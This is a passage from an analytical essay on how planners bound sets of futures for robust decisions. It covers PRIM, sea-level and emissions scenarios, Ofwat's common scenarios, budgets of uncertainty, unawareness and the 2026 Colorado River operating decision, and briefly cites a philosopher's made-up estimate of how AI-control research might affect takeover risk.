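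Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen addressed a different flaw in PRIM, which appears when some factors are categories. Removing a category can take out a third of the futures, while removing a slice of a numerical factor takes out only a few. PRIM's original rule ranks cuts only by density, the share of the remaining futures in which the plan fails, so it tends to favour large cuts. Suppose the plan fails in 30 of 110 futures. Removing a category of 40 futures, 5 of them failures, raises density from 27 to 36 percent. Removing a slice of 5 futures, none of them failures, raises it only to 29 percent. The original rule therefore removes the category and loses a sixth of the coverage.

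Friedman and Fisher had already suggested a fix, which is to divide the gain in density by the number of futures removed. In the example, removing the category raises density by 0.21 percentage points per future, and removing the thin slice raises it by 0.26, so the algorithm removes the slice. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared the two rules on three sets of simulations. On the renewable-energy data, where every factor is numerical, the results were identical until density reached 100 percent. On 286 simulations of the world economy, the differences were minor. On 20,000 simulations of the European energy system, with 46 factors of mixed types, the new rule produced boxes with better coverage and density.

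Ter Horst and colleagues compared PRIM with two possible replacements, both of which repeatedly split the futures into two groups. CART (Classification and Regression Trees) splits them at a value of one factor at a time. HHCART(D), a variant of CART, can also split them along a slanted line, which should help with diagonal boundaries like the utility's. The researchers drew a tilted rectangle and a barbell, blurred their edges, and gave each algorithm 10,000 points from which to recover the shapes.

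| Shape and algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle, CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle, HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell, PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell, CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell, HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

HHCART(D) scored slightly better than PRIM on the rectangle, but its rules were much harder to read. Its single region for the barbell needed four inequalities, each combining both factors. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, partly because it lets analysts choose from a sequence of boxes, while CART produces only one answer.

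The comparison supports PRIM on readability more than on reliability. With two factors and 10,000 points, even the late slices contain plenty of data, so the test avoids the conditions in which PRIM's boxes are least stable. The researchers' test procedure allows up to 30 factors, but they stopped at two because HHCART(D) had shown no clear advantage. They also find that few proposed improvements to scenario discovery have been widely adopted. The main exception is the rule that Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested, which became the default in the most widely used software.

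## How planners justify where the set ends

Scenario discovery can find failures only within the ranges that analysts sample, and moving the dry edge of a range was enough to reverse the choice between plans A and B. An agency therefore has to defend where it ends its set, often to people who prefer the plan that a different edge would favour.

### Past events and short records

The historical record is the easiest basis to defend, because nobody can call a drought implausible if it has already happened. But the record is usually too short to include the worst drought that even an unchanged climate can produce.

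The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) shows how a short record can mislead a planner. Satellites have measured sea level off California since 1993. It hardly rose in the first fifteen years and rose substantially in the next fifteen, because El Niño and a slower cycle in the Pacific had temporarily hidden the trend. A planner who relied on the satellites alone in 2008 could have defended a set that included almost no rise. Over the full thirty years, sea level rose 0.9 inches a decade. Even that rate may be too low to plan with, since the council expects California to follow the global average, now rising 1.7 inches a decade.

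Researchers can extend some records by centuries. Trees in the Colorado basin tend to grow wider rings in wet years. In *Medieval Drought in the Upper Colorado River Basin*, Meko and colleagues (2007) used those rings to estimate the river's flow back to the year 762. They found a drought in the mid-1100s in which flow averaged more than 15 percent below normal for 25 years. Planners who include it are testing against a drought that probably happened, though no gauge recorded it. However, it occurred before greenhouse gases warmed the basin. If the same shortage of rain returned now, more water would evaporate and the river would carry even less. Planners can adjust the old drought for higher temperatures, but the edge of the set then depends on a climate model as well as on the tree rings.

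### What an ensemble of models leaves out

Climate models can produce futures warmer than any on record. They also keep heat and rainfall physically consistent within each future, which sampling the two independently does not. An agency can then end its set at the most extreme results from a large group of models.

Agreement among many climate models is weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers borrow ideas and code from one another and their models can therefore all be wrong in the same direction. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) traced these connections in *Climate Model Genealogy* and concluded that the latest models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation.

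Suppose each model's projection of a river's inflow contains two normally distributed errors. All the models share the first, which has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The second differs from model to model and has a standard deviation of 1 point. In a large ensemble, about 95 percent of the models fall within 2 points of the average, so a planner might end the set there. But averaging cancels only the individual errors, so the truth lies more than 2 points from the average about 32 percent of the time. Adding more models of the same kind would not reduce that figure. Ensembles of reward models in AI training can have the same weakness.

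Ice sheets are the main example in sea-level research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has low confidence in estimates of how fast parts of Antarctica might collapse, because scientists do not fully understand the physics and current models represent it incompletely. If every model in an ensemble omits such a collapse, adding more runs will not capture the resulting rise. The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea-Level Rise Guidance* (2018) gives the probability that the ensemble will predict a certain rise, and warns that its projections "do not provide actual probabilities of occurrence".

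### California's extreme sea-level case

In 2018, the council dealt with the missing ice by adding an extreme scenario called H++. For San Francisco under high emissions, its ordinary projections gave a likely sea-level rise of 1.6 to 3.4 feet by 2100, and a 1 in 200 chance of at least 6.9 feet. H++ gave 10.2 feet, without a probability. It came from a national scenario with a global rise of 8.2 feet. The designers of that scenario drew on new simulations of Antarctic ice and on other researchers' estimates of the largest physically plausible rise.

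Another state assessment included the same Antarctic simulations in its probabilities, but the council's scientific advisers kept them separate because the physics was so uncertain. Keeping them separate probably made the guidance easier to use, since readers could see which column depended on the new research.

In 2024 the council withdrew H++. Newer research suggested that rapid ice loss was unlikely to add much to sea level until late in the century, and the council judged the H++ path "not physically plausible" because it rose too much too soon. Two of the new scenarios, the higher of which is called High, use an updated version of the evidence behind H++.

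| Year | H++, San Francisco (2018) | High, state average (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.0 ft | 0.4 ft |
| 2050 | 2.7 ft | 1.2 ft |
| 2100 | 10.2 ft | 6.6 ft |
| 2150 | 21.9 ft | 11.9 ft |

The comparison is approximate because land rises or sinks at different rates along the coast, but a sea wall designed for H++ in 2050 would have had to handle more than twice the rise in the new scenario. The California Ocean Protection Council acknowledged in 2018 that the sea was not following the H++ path at the time, but argued that nobody could rule it out for the second half of the century. That was a much stronger reason to plan for a high figure in 2100 than for one in 2030.

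When scientists know that their models omit something, an expert high-end case may be the only way to include it in the set. But such cases often depend on a few recent studies, so they can change quickly, and the next change could be upwards. The California Ocean Protection Council mentions newer studies in which rapid ice loss begins within decades. It expects most of the resulting sea level rise to come after 2100, but it does not rule out more than 11.9 feet by 2150.

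If H++ is revised downward, an agency that built sea walls for it has only spent more than it needed to. An upward revision would be worse, because every wall designed to the old limit might no longer be guaranteed to hold across the whole set.

### The highest-emissions pathway

Sea level also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit. For its high case in 2018, California used a pathway called RCP8.5, in which global emissions nearly double between 2015 and 2050. The next generation of climate models used a successor called SSP5-8.5.

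Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the scenarios that research groups all run on their different models in CMIP7, the newest round of climate modelling. They conclude that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

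The scenario designers call a pathway plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, and they set emissions in their highest scenario as high as they considered plausible. In it, governments abandon climate policies, the cost of renewable energy may stop falling, and countries compete instead of cooperating. Global emissions in 2100 are about a third higher than today's. The scenario uses more fossil fuel than companies could extract from known deposits at current prices and with current technology, but less than geologists estimate exists. The designers sent drafts to an advisory group of about 80 people and held open reviews.

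The bottom of the range moved too. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the IAMC, a consortium of modelling teams, notes that even the lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. Van Vuuren and colleagues instead use their low scenarios to explore how far warming might exceed 1.5 °C and how quickly it could return to that level.

Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that plausibility is "a subjective judgment" and that the future may fall outside their range. They give no probabilities because researchers do not agree on the choices needed to calculate them. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that without a formal assessment of plausibility, unknown factors determine the highest scenario. This objection has some force. Review by many people can show that they share a judgment, but it does not produce a test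 that another group could apply independently. Still, readers can check the fuel totals and dispute the reasons for each assumption. The commentary also claims that the field gives priority to the most extreme scenario possible, but this claim fits poorly with the decision to lower the top of the range.

The dispute has also become political. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, report that the president of the United States treated the decision as an admission that United Nations projections had been wrong. Van Vuuren and colleagues make the narrower claim that events have made the pathway implausible, though they acknowledge that researchers had already criticised the most extreme scenarios. Some of the confusion comes from the pathway's label. California's 2018 guidance called it "business-as-usual" and stated that world emissions were following it. An unlikely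 extreme can still be a useful test, but it is a bad description of where the world is heading. Van Vuuren and colleagues stress that their new top scenario is not business as usual.

None of their scenarios includes the damage climate change would do to farming, economic growth or anything else, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that their judgements of plausibility depend on this assumption of no damage, and that it matters most in the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

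Planners who need an upper limit for temperature, rainfall or sea level have to justify it separately, because a limit on emissions does not set a limit on warming. The central estimate for the new top scenario is almost 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, but the IAMC explainer adds that warming could exceed 4 °C, because scientists are uncertain how strongly the climate will respond.

The change also affects California's 2024 scenarios. The state's High scenario occurs only with high emissions and draws mainly on simulations that combine the highest-emissions pathways with rapid ice loss. A rise of 6.6 feet by 2100 may still be possible with less warming if ice responds more strongly to it, but the council will need a new argument for that figure.

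### A regulator's common scenarios

Water companies in England and Wales recover the cost of approved investments from their customers. If each company chose its own scenarios, it could pick severe ones to justify more spending, or mild ones to make a cheap plan look adequate. Ofwat, the economic regulator, gave all the companies the same scenarios for its 2024 price review.

Loveday reported in 2021 that Ofwat had proposed eight scenarios, a high and a low case for each of four factors: climate change, technology, demand and environmental ambition. Environmental ambition became a scenario for how far companies must cut the water they take from rivers and aquifers. According to The Water Report (2022), companies had to test their whole programme of new investment against the final scenarios.

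Ofwat's *PR24 Final Methodology submission table guidance* (2023) tells companies to aim to meet their performance targets under at least all the common scenarios, and to report the spending needed in each. Because the scenarios are common, a company can't make the test easier by choosing its own set. If one company's costs double under severe climate change and another's rise by a tenth, the difference can't come from their choice of climate scenario.

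Companies put investments that are worthwhile in a wide range of futures into a core pathway, along with whatever they need to meet short-term requirements or keep options open. Other investments go into alternative pathways, which are used only in certain circumstances. For each alternative, the company gives the latest year it could decide to switch and the percentage likelihood that it will switch by 2050. These percentages reintroduce probability, so a company that can't leave out a severe future can still assign a low likelihood to the pathway that deals with it. Ofwat therefore needs to scrutinise the percentages as well as the scenarios.

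The main risk of a common set is that if the regulator leaves a danger out of the eight scenarios, all the companies could be unprepared for it at once. Ofwat partly guards against this by letting companies add their own scenarios. South East Water added one with slower progress on water efficiency and on managing the land around its water sources.

Planners can also miss combinations of problems. The common scenarios vary one factor at a time, but the Inland Empire agency's plan failed mostly when three problems occurred together. If a company tested only the common scenarios, its plan could pass them all and still fail when high demand coincided with severe climate change.

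### A budget of uncertainty

Robust optimisation is the mathematical search for plans that work throughout a set. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) gives a formula for how large that set should be. The formula applies when many quantities are uncertain and unlikely to take their worst values together.

Suppose a company has 100 boreholes. It expects each to yield 1 megalitre of water a day, but any of them could yield up to 0.2 megalitres more or less. If the set includes the case in which every borehole does its worst, the company can rely on only 80 megalitres. Bertsimas and Sim limit how much can go wrong at once. Let $z_j$ be the shortfall at borehole $j$ as a fraction of the largest possible shortfall, with a negative value for a surplus. The set is then

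$$S_\Gamma = \Big\{ z :\ |z_j| \le 1 \text{ for every } j,\ \ \sum_{j=1}^{n} |z_j| \le \Gamma \Big\},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the budget of uncertainty and $n$ is the number of boreholes. The worst total yield in the set is $100 - 0.2\,\Gamma$, which occurs when $\Gamma$ boreholes do their worst and the rest perform as expected.

The company may still meet conditions outside the set. But if the shortfalls are independent of one another and symmetric around zero, then

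$$P(\text{yield} < 100 - 0.2\,\Gamma)\ \le\ e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

The yield falls below the guaranteed level only if the total shortfall exceeds the total surplus by more than $\Gamma$. This is unlikely with many independent boreholes, because good and bad results tend to offset each other.

| Budget, $\Gamma$ | Guaranteed yield | Chance of less, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 61% |
| 20 | 96 | 14% |
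| 30 | 94 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 92 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 80 | 0 |

With a budget of 30, the company gives up 6 megalitres instead of 20 and accepts a risk of at most about 1 percent. The budget needed for a given bound grows only with the square root of the number of boreholes, so it is a smaller share of the total when there are more of them. With 10,000 boreholes, a budget of 300 gives the same 1.1 percent bound and is 3 percent of the total instead of 30 percent.

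The company does not need to know the full probability distribution of each yield to use the bound, but the bound depends heavily on the yields being independent. Suppose all 100 boreholes tap the same aquifer, so their yields rise and fall by the same percentage, and every change between a 20 percent drop and a 20 percent gain is equally likely. The total is then below 94 whenever the drop exceeds 6 percent, which happens 35 percent of the time.

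Drought has this effect on real water supplies. A company can treat drought as a separate factor and apply the budget only to problems specific to each borehole, such as pump failures. It then needs another way to justify how severe a drought it includes. It also needs evidence for the limit of 0.2 megalitres, because the formula describes only how individual errors combine.

### Larger sets for graver decisions

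A utility may want a wider set when it chooses a site for a treatment works than when it schedules repairs. The philosophers Brian Hill, in *Confidence and Decision* (2013), and Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), developed a way to do this with sets of probability distributions. A planner starts with several sets, each inside the next, and has more confidence in the larger ones because they rule out less. The stakes of a decision determine how much confidence it needs, and therefore which set the planner uses.

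Suppose a utility's planners are fairly confident that the chance of inflow falling by more than 15 percent is between 10 and 20 percent, and very confident that it is between 5 and 40 percent. Plan A fails if inflow falls that far, and the utility will accept a chance of failure of up to 25 percent. If failure would mean a ban on watering gardens, the planners use the narrow set and accept the plan, because the chance of failure is at most 20 percent. They use the wide set if failure would close a factory, and reject the plan because the chance could be as high as 40 percent.

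Expected-utility theory already gives more weight to a larger loss, and the utility could also lower its 25 percent limit. Under Hill and Bradley's proposal, the stakes also determine how sure planners must be of the probabilities themselves. Scientists can supply the nested sets while officials decide how much confidence each kind of decision needs. Officials then have to make that choice openly, and they may not all choose the same level.

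California's 2018 guidance applied a similar principle to sets of sea levels. For San Francisco in 2100 with high emissions, it recommended planning for 3.4 feet if an agency had low risk aversion, 6.9 feet if it had medium to high aversion, and 10.2 feet, the H++ figure, if it had extreme aversion. In its slides, the California Coastal Commission (2018), which regulates coastal development, reserves H++ for projects that have little ability to adapt and that, if the sea rose that much, would be irreversibly destroyed, be very expensive to repair, or seriously harm public health, safety or the environment. The commission's example is a wastewater plant at Morro Bay, which it refused to permit in order to encourage a safer site.

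This approach lets a car park meet a lower standard than a sewage works. But it gives developers a reason to describe their projects as minor or easy to adapt. It also makes the most serious decisions depend on the outer edge of the set, where the evidence is usually weakest. For example, the projects with the most to lose had to plan for California's H++ scenario, which the state later withdrew.

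### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Hill and Bradley's sets contain different probabilities for the same list of possibilities, so enlarging the sets can't add a missing possibility. None of the other grounds solves this problem. Engineers who had listed only the common causes of levee failure would not have found the Secchia's burrowing animals by widening the range for any of those causes.

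Philosophers and economists call this problem unawareness. Helgeson cites Karni and Vierø's work on how people can allow for an incomplete list. One of their principles is that someone who discovers a new possibility should keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportions. Suppose engineers thought a levee twice as likely to fail by overflowing as by leaking. If they then learn that animals dig into levees, and give burrows a 10 percent chance of being the cause, they should assign 60 percent to overflowing and 30 percent to leaking. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a discovery can change the old proportions as well. Learning about burrows might reasonably make engineers more worried about leaks of every kind. Neither view settles how much probability to reserve for causes they have yet to discover.

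DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, reaches the more radical conclusion that when people try to assess the total effect of their actions on everyone, everywhere and for all time, they should suspend judgment about which strategy does the most good. He groups everything that nobody has thought of into a "catch-all" hypothesis and argues that the evidence allows many different estimates of its effects. He counts one strategy as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every estimate, and he thinks this almost never happens when all these effects are counted.

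His example is research on controlling AI systems. He supposes that it could lower the chance of an AI takeover by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1, perhaps by making companies complacent. He admits that he made up the numbers but argues that a single precise figure would be even more arbitrary.

The argument is much weaker for a utility that wants to keep reservoirs above a certain level for thirty years. DiGiovanni regards local goals as less sensitive to unawareness, and a utility has to choose something in any case. His warning about bias is more useful to planners. He points out that people's interests, their reading and the people they talk to affect which new possibilities occur to them. The engineers who designed a plan may therefore think mostly of dangers that it already handles.

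Planners can reduce this bias by asking outsiders to look for failures, as Lempert and colleagues did with their panel of experts. They can also avoid commitments that depend on the set being complete. California plans to revise its sea-level guidance about every five years and recommends that agencies adapt in stages, so that agencies can respond to dangers missing from their first set if the warning comes in time.

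## The Colorado River decision of 2026

The Bureau of Reclamation faced most of these problems at once when it had to replace its 2007 rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, which expired in 2026. Federal law required an environmental impact statement, a public comparison of the options and their effects. The Bureau published a draft in January 2026, took comments until early March and published the final version in July. The Department of the Interior, which oversees the Bureau, signed the decision on 21 August, although the seven US states that share the river had not agreed on a plan.

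The Bureau of Reclamation says it uses a set of futures partly because probabilistic projections in earlier planning "did not convey the actual risks" and contributed to weak protection against the drought. The draft statement contains more than 100 analyses of robustness and failure conditions, covering 17 subjects such as water deliveries, hydropower and fish. The Bureau also built a website where people could design operating rules and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The site helped to shape two of the options in the draft.

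### Five sources of river flow

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the draft, explains where the 400 flow sequences came from.

| Source | Sequences used | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | all 36 | flows from 1988 to 2023, a period 11 percent drier than the full record |
| CMIP5-LOCA | all 64 | climate-model projections, half of them using the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5 |
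| Drying with Variability | all 100 | past flows rearranged to match wet and dry spells in tree rings, with a declining trend and larger swings |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | 50 of 100 | flows drawn at random from a drought between 1576 and 1600 |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | 150 of 5,600 | flows from older climate models, in an order taken from tree rings |

The Bureau and Utah State University developed the third group after comparing the existing groups and finding that none combined a long-term decline in flow with variability that stayed the same or increased.

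Together, the first three groups cover a wide range of conditions but leave gaps within it. The Bureau filled these with sequences from the last two groups, which it selected with an algorithm that Kennard and Stone published in 1969. It described each sequence by 13 statistics, including the driest single year, the wettest five years and the average flow from 2027 to 2056. The algorithm then adds one sequence at a time. If $S$ is the set so far and $d$ measures how different two sequences are, the next addition is the candidate $c$ that achieves

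$$\max_{c}\ \min_{s \in S}\ d(c,s).$$

The algorithm finds each candidate's closest match in the set and adds the candidate that is farthest from its closest match. The Bureau measured distance in a way that accounts for correlation between the statistics, so a long drought that lowers both the five-year and the ten-year minimum does not count more than once.

For example, suppose that average flow is the only statistic and the set contains sequences averaging 9, 10, 13 and 14 million acre-feet a year. The candidates average 9.5, 11.5, 13.5 and 16. The algorithm first adds 16, which is 2 away from its closest match, and then 11.5, which is 1.5 away. The other two are each 0.5 away from a sequence already in the set. The method therefore extends the set's range as well as filling gaps within it.

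The Bureau selected 50 sequences from the old drought in this way and then 150 from the last group. Across the full set, average flow to 2060 ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. The river averaged 14.6 million from 1906 to 2024 and 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. More than a quarter of the sequences are drier than the 2000 to 2024 average, and at least half of the set contain a ten-year drought worse than any on record.

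The algorithm picked half the sequences behind the 1,200 futures because they were unlike the others, so the percentage of futures in which an option succeeds is a poor estimate of its chance of success. In the draft, the Bureau explains that it uses the percentages to rank the options, not to predict how likely they are to succeed. But in the final statement, it says that the higher the percentage, "the more likely" Lake Powell is to stay above the lowest level for generating power. Mogensen and Thorstad warned that counting futures brings probabilities back in this way.

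### The sequences that were too wet

Before choosing the last 150 sequences, the Bureau removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates for being too wet, so that "dubious high flows" from the older climate models would not make the whole set wetter. An algorithm that selects for unusual sequences will tend to pick dubious extremes first.

The Bureau removed a candidate sequence if it exceeded any of four limits: 26.45 million acre-feet in its wettest year, an average of 26.11 million over its wettest two years, an average of 24.61 million over its wettest five years, and an average of 16.47 million from 2027 to 2056. These limits were the highest values in the Stress Test, Paleo Drought and Drying with Variability groups. All three groups lean towards drought, so they are an odd standard for deciding when a sequence is too wet.

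The appendix describes no comparable filter for dry sequences. A candidate could therefore be drier than everything else in the set and remain eligible, and the algorithm would be more likely to select it because it was different. The Bureau said it filtered wet sequences because the high flows were dubious, but it did not apply the same test to the newer climate models, keeping all 64 of their sequences, including those that average well above 16.47. Treating wet and dry sequences differently could be justified on other grounds, since the Bureau expects a drier river and leaving out a realistic drought could do more harm than including an unrealistic one.

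The filter therefore did not narrow the range of the set, but it probably made the set drier on average and lowered the success percentages. It should have had less effect on the ranking, because removing a wet future in which every option succeeds takes one success from each. The filter matters more for goals that fail in wet conditions, such as avoiding use of the spillway at Glen Canyon Dam, which forms Lake Powell, because it removed some of the hardest futures for those goals. The Bureau could have measured these effects by repeating the analysis without the filter.

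### How the options performed

The options differ mainly in how much water they release from Lake Powell and how far they cut deliveries from Lake Mead, which supplies Arizona, California and Nevada. No Action returns to the approach used before 2007. Supply Driven sets Lake Powell's release at 65 percent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. Natural flow is the flow the river would have without dams or human use upstream. The Bureau tested Supply Driven with cuts shared by priority of water rights and with cuts shared proportionally. The Preferred option first appeared in the final statement.

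The table gives the final statement's results. The percentages are the share of futures in which each lake stays above the stated level in every month from 2027 to 2039. The last two columns give thresholds for average natural flow from 2027 to 2036. If the flow is at or below the threshold, the Bureau expects the lake to fall below the stated level at least once. Cuts and flows are in million acre-feet a year, and the cuts include assumed reductions for Mexico.

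| Option | Largest planned cut | Powell above 3,500 feet | Mead above 975 feet | Flow at which Powell fails | Flow at which Mead fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 | 14.5 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| Supply Driven, by priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Supply Driven, proportional | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 | 9.7 |
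| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 | 10.0 |

The options with larger cuts generally protect the reservoirs better, so choosing a best option from the table requires a judgement about how much water users should give up. The ranking also depends on the lake, with Maximum Operational Flexibility doing best at Lake Powell and proportional Supply Driven at Lake Mead.

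No Action did much better in the draft, where Lake Powell stayed above 3,500 feet until 2060 in 20 percent of futures. In those futures the lake also stayed above that level until 2039, so the draft's figure for the shorter period must have been at least 20 percent, compared with 4 percent in the final statement. The Bureau must have made its assumptions harsher between the two documents. Lower starting levels are a likely reason, because the winter of 2025–2026 had the lowest snowpack on record.

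### Droughts that would defeat each option

The Bureau of Reclamation identified the failure conditions in the draft by applying PRIM, the algorithm behind most scenario discovery, to one flow statistic at a time. It chose each threshold so that about 90 percent of the futures on the safe side succeeded. Under the Supply Driven option, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet in any future with a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The Bureau concluded that the option would probably fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past.

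The final statement gives 12.5 for the same option, but that figure is for the ten years from 2027 to 2036, while the draft's 11.9 is for the driest ten years at any time before 2060.

The historical comparison changed while the Bureau was working. The Bureau now estimates that 2017 to 2026 will be the driest decade on record, at about 11.5, which is below Lake Mead's failure threshold of 11.6 under current operations. The final statement lists no past decade dry enough to reach that threshold.

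The Bureau calls the Preferred option "reasonably unlikely" to fail in its first ten years, because the flows that would make it fail are about 15 percent below those of 2012 to 2021. Compared with the new record, the margin is only about 12 percent. Many failures also occur at average flows above that threshold. In the set as the draft describes it, nearly three quarters of the sequences average more than 12.4 from 2027 to 2039, but the Preferred option keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in only 58 percent of futures. It must therefore fail in more than a tenth of futures despite average flows well above the 10.1 threshold. Some of these failures may come after 2036. Others may happen because a lake that starts very low can drop below 3,500 feet after a few dry years, even if the decade is not especially dry.

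### When every option fails

Carly Jerla, the Bureau's coordinator for the study, told a public meeting that "in critically dry periods, all alternatives have unacceptable performance," according to Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026), six specialists on the river who commented on the draft.

The option added in July did not change this. The final statement counts a future as critically dry if flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year from 2027 to 2036. In those futures, the Preferred option keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 62 percent of months, compared with 87 percent for Maximum Operational Flexibility and 20 percent for Basic Coordination. The Preferred option does better at Lake Mead than the other two most protective options, but the lake is still below 975 feet in 49 percent of months.

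Castle and colleagues praise the Bureau's attempt to analyse deep uncertainty but argue that it should judge the options mainly on dry and critically dry futures. By the draft's categories, half the years from 2000 to 2025 were dry or critically dry. Flow averaged 10.8 million acre-feet a year from 2020 to 2025. They also ask for one option that performs well in dry futures and another that performs well in critically dry ones, even if the states would never accept them, so that the public can see how large the necessary cuts would be.

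The final statement partly meets the first request. Its main comparison of the options covers only futures that average less than 13 million acre-feet a year over the first decade, divided into four levels of dryness. This helps because the options differ most in the driest futures, though all of them perform badly there. For critically dry futures, the statement does not meet the second request. Readers can tell from the Bureau's list of options that cuts of 4 million acre-feet would not be enough, but they can't tell what would be enough.

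### The assumption about upstream demand

Castle and colleagues also objected to the Bureau's assumption about how much water people will use upstream of Lake Powell. Through their joint commission, the four Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) supplied a demand schedule that rises from 5.46 million acre-feet in 2027 to 5.99 million in 2060. Castle and colleagues calculate that this is 40 to 50 percent above recent demand. They add that the commission has estimated the most its states could use at 5.183 million acre-feet. Assuming higher use upstream leaves less water reaching Lake Powell, which makes every option look worse.

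The model partly corrects the error because it reduces use when local streams run short. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), another appendix to the draft, repeats the simulations with five other demand assumptions. The table gives the percentage of futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060. In the table, Supply Driven shares cuts by priority.

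| Upstream demand, million acre-feet | Basic Coordination | Supply Driven | Enhanced Coordination | Maximum Operational Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 37% | 62% | 86% | 95% |
| 5.0 | 34% | 44% | 84% | 93% |
| 5.5 | 27% | 27% | 82% | 91% |
| 6.0 | 24% | 19% | 80% | 88% |
| the states' schedule | 25% | 24% | 82% | 87% |

Castle and colleagues conceded that demand does not seem to have a large effect on the main results in dry years. That is true for most of the options, and the same two score highest at Lake Powell at every demand level. But Supply Driven's score there falls from 62 percent to 19 percent as demand rises. Its release depends on natural flow, which upstream use does not affect, so all the extra use comes out of Lake Powell. Lake Mead receives the same water either way, and the option's score there stays at 71 percent.

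Supply Driven also moves from slightly behind Basic Coordination under the states' schedule to far ahead of it if demand is 4.5 million acre-feet. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because actual use averaged 3.77 million acre-feet over the previous ten years, and in dry conditions the model reproduces that amount when demand is between 4.5 and 5.0 million. The assumption that Castle and colleagues criticised therefore made Supply Driven look much worse than it probably is, although they did not make this point themselves.

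It also weakens the finding about the ten-year drought. Supply Driven's threshold was only 0.1 million acre-feet above the worst decade on record, but it varies by 1.2 million acre-feet across the range of demand assumptions. The Bureau is right that the threshold does not depend on which flow sequences are correct, but it does depend on how much water people use upstream. With lower demand, the option might withstand a repeat of 2012 to 2021.

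### What counts as success

The City of Phoenix (2026), which gets 40 percent of the water it delivers from the Colorado, called the Bureau's use of these methods a fundamental advance in planning but objected to the thresholds. It wrote that the thresholds for several goals "lack a stated analytic basis", and that some reservoir levels and city deliveries the Bureau counts as successes would cause dangerous disruption. It added that the options often failed to meet even these thresholds.

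In the final statement, the Bureau says that it set minimum levels of performance by considering expert advice, how bad a failure would be, historical data, and what would probably happen if current operations and recent flows continued. The details for each goal are in technical appendices. The last consideration supports part of the city's complaint. If current operations would produce poor results, a threshold based on those results describes what people can expect, which may be well below what they need.

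The reservoir thresholds have a clearer basis, because each is slightly above the lowest level at which its dam can generate power. For Hoover Dam, which forms Lake Mead, that level is 950 feet, so the threshold of 975 leaves a margin of 25 feet. But the August decision uses a margin of 50 feet at Lake Mead, where the Bureau has less room to adjust because it must deliver any water order it has already approved. The Department will therefore start consulting on further cuts if it expects the lake to fall below 1,000 feet, whereas the analysis counts a future as a success as long as the lake stays above 975.

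A pass-or-fail measure also leaves out how severe a failure is. Phoenix objected that the draft barely examined what would happen if a reservoir reached dead pool, the level at which water can no longer flow past the dam. The draft also estimated economic losses for farming and recreation but not for cities and industry, which account for most of the region's economy. Castle and colleagues also objected to the omission of cities and industry. Choosing different futures could not have corrected this omission, because it concerns how the Bureau valued the results.

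### The decision and its two-year rules

The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) sets limits for ten years, from 2027 to 2036, without fixing the operating rules. The Department expects to issue new rules about every two years, within these limits:

- Cuts to Arizona, California and Nevada of up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year.
- Releases from Lake Powell of between 5.0 and 12.0 million acre-feet a year.
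- Storage of conserved water of up to 3.0 million acre-feet in Lake Powell and 8.0 in Lake Mead.

The Department must consult the states, tribes and other affected parties if it expects Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000. The first set of rules, for 2027 and 2028, came out with the decision. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), both lakes reached record lows that month.

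The rules for the Preferred option did not exist yet, so the Bureau simulated one example of what they might be. The Department stresses that it has not adopted the example's assumptions about the size of cuts, how users would share them or how much water people would conserve. The 58 percent for Lake Powell and the 72 percent for Lake Mead therefore apply to the example, and future rules within the limits could perform better or worse. In terms of a conditional guarantee, the Bureau tested a plan $x$ over its set, but the Department adopted a range of plans that includes something like $x$.

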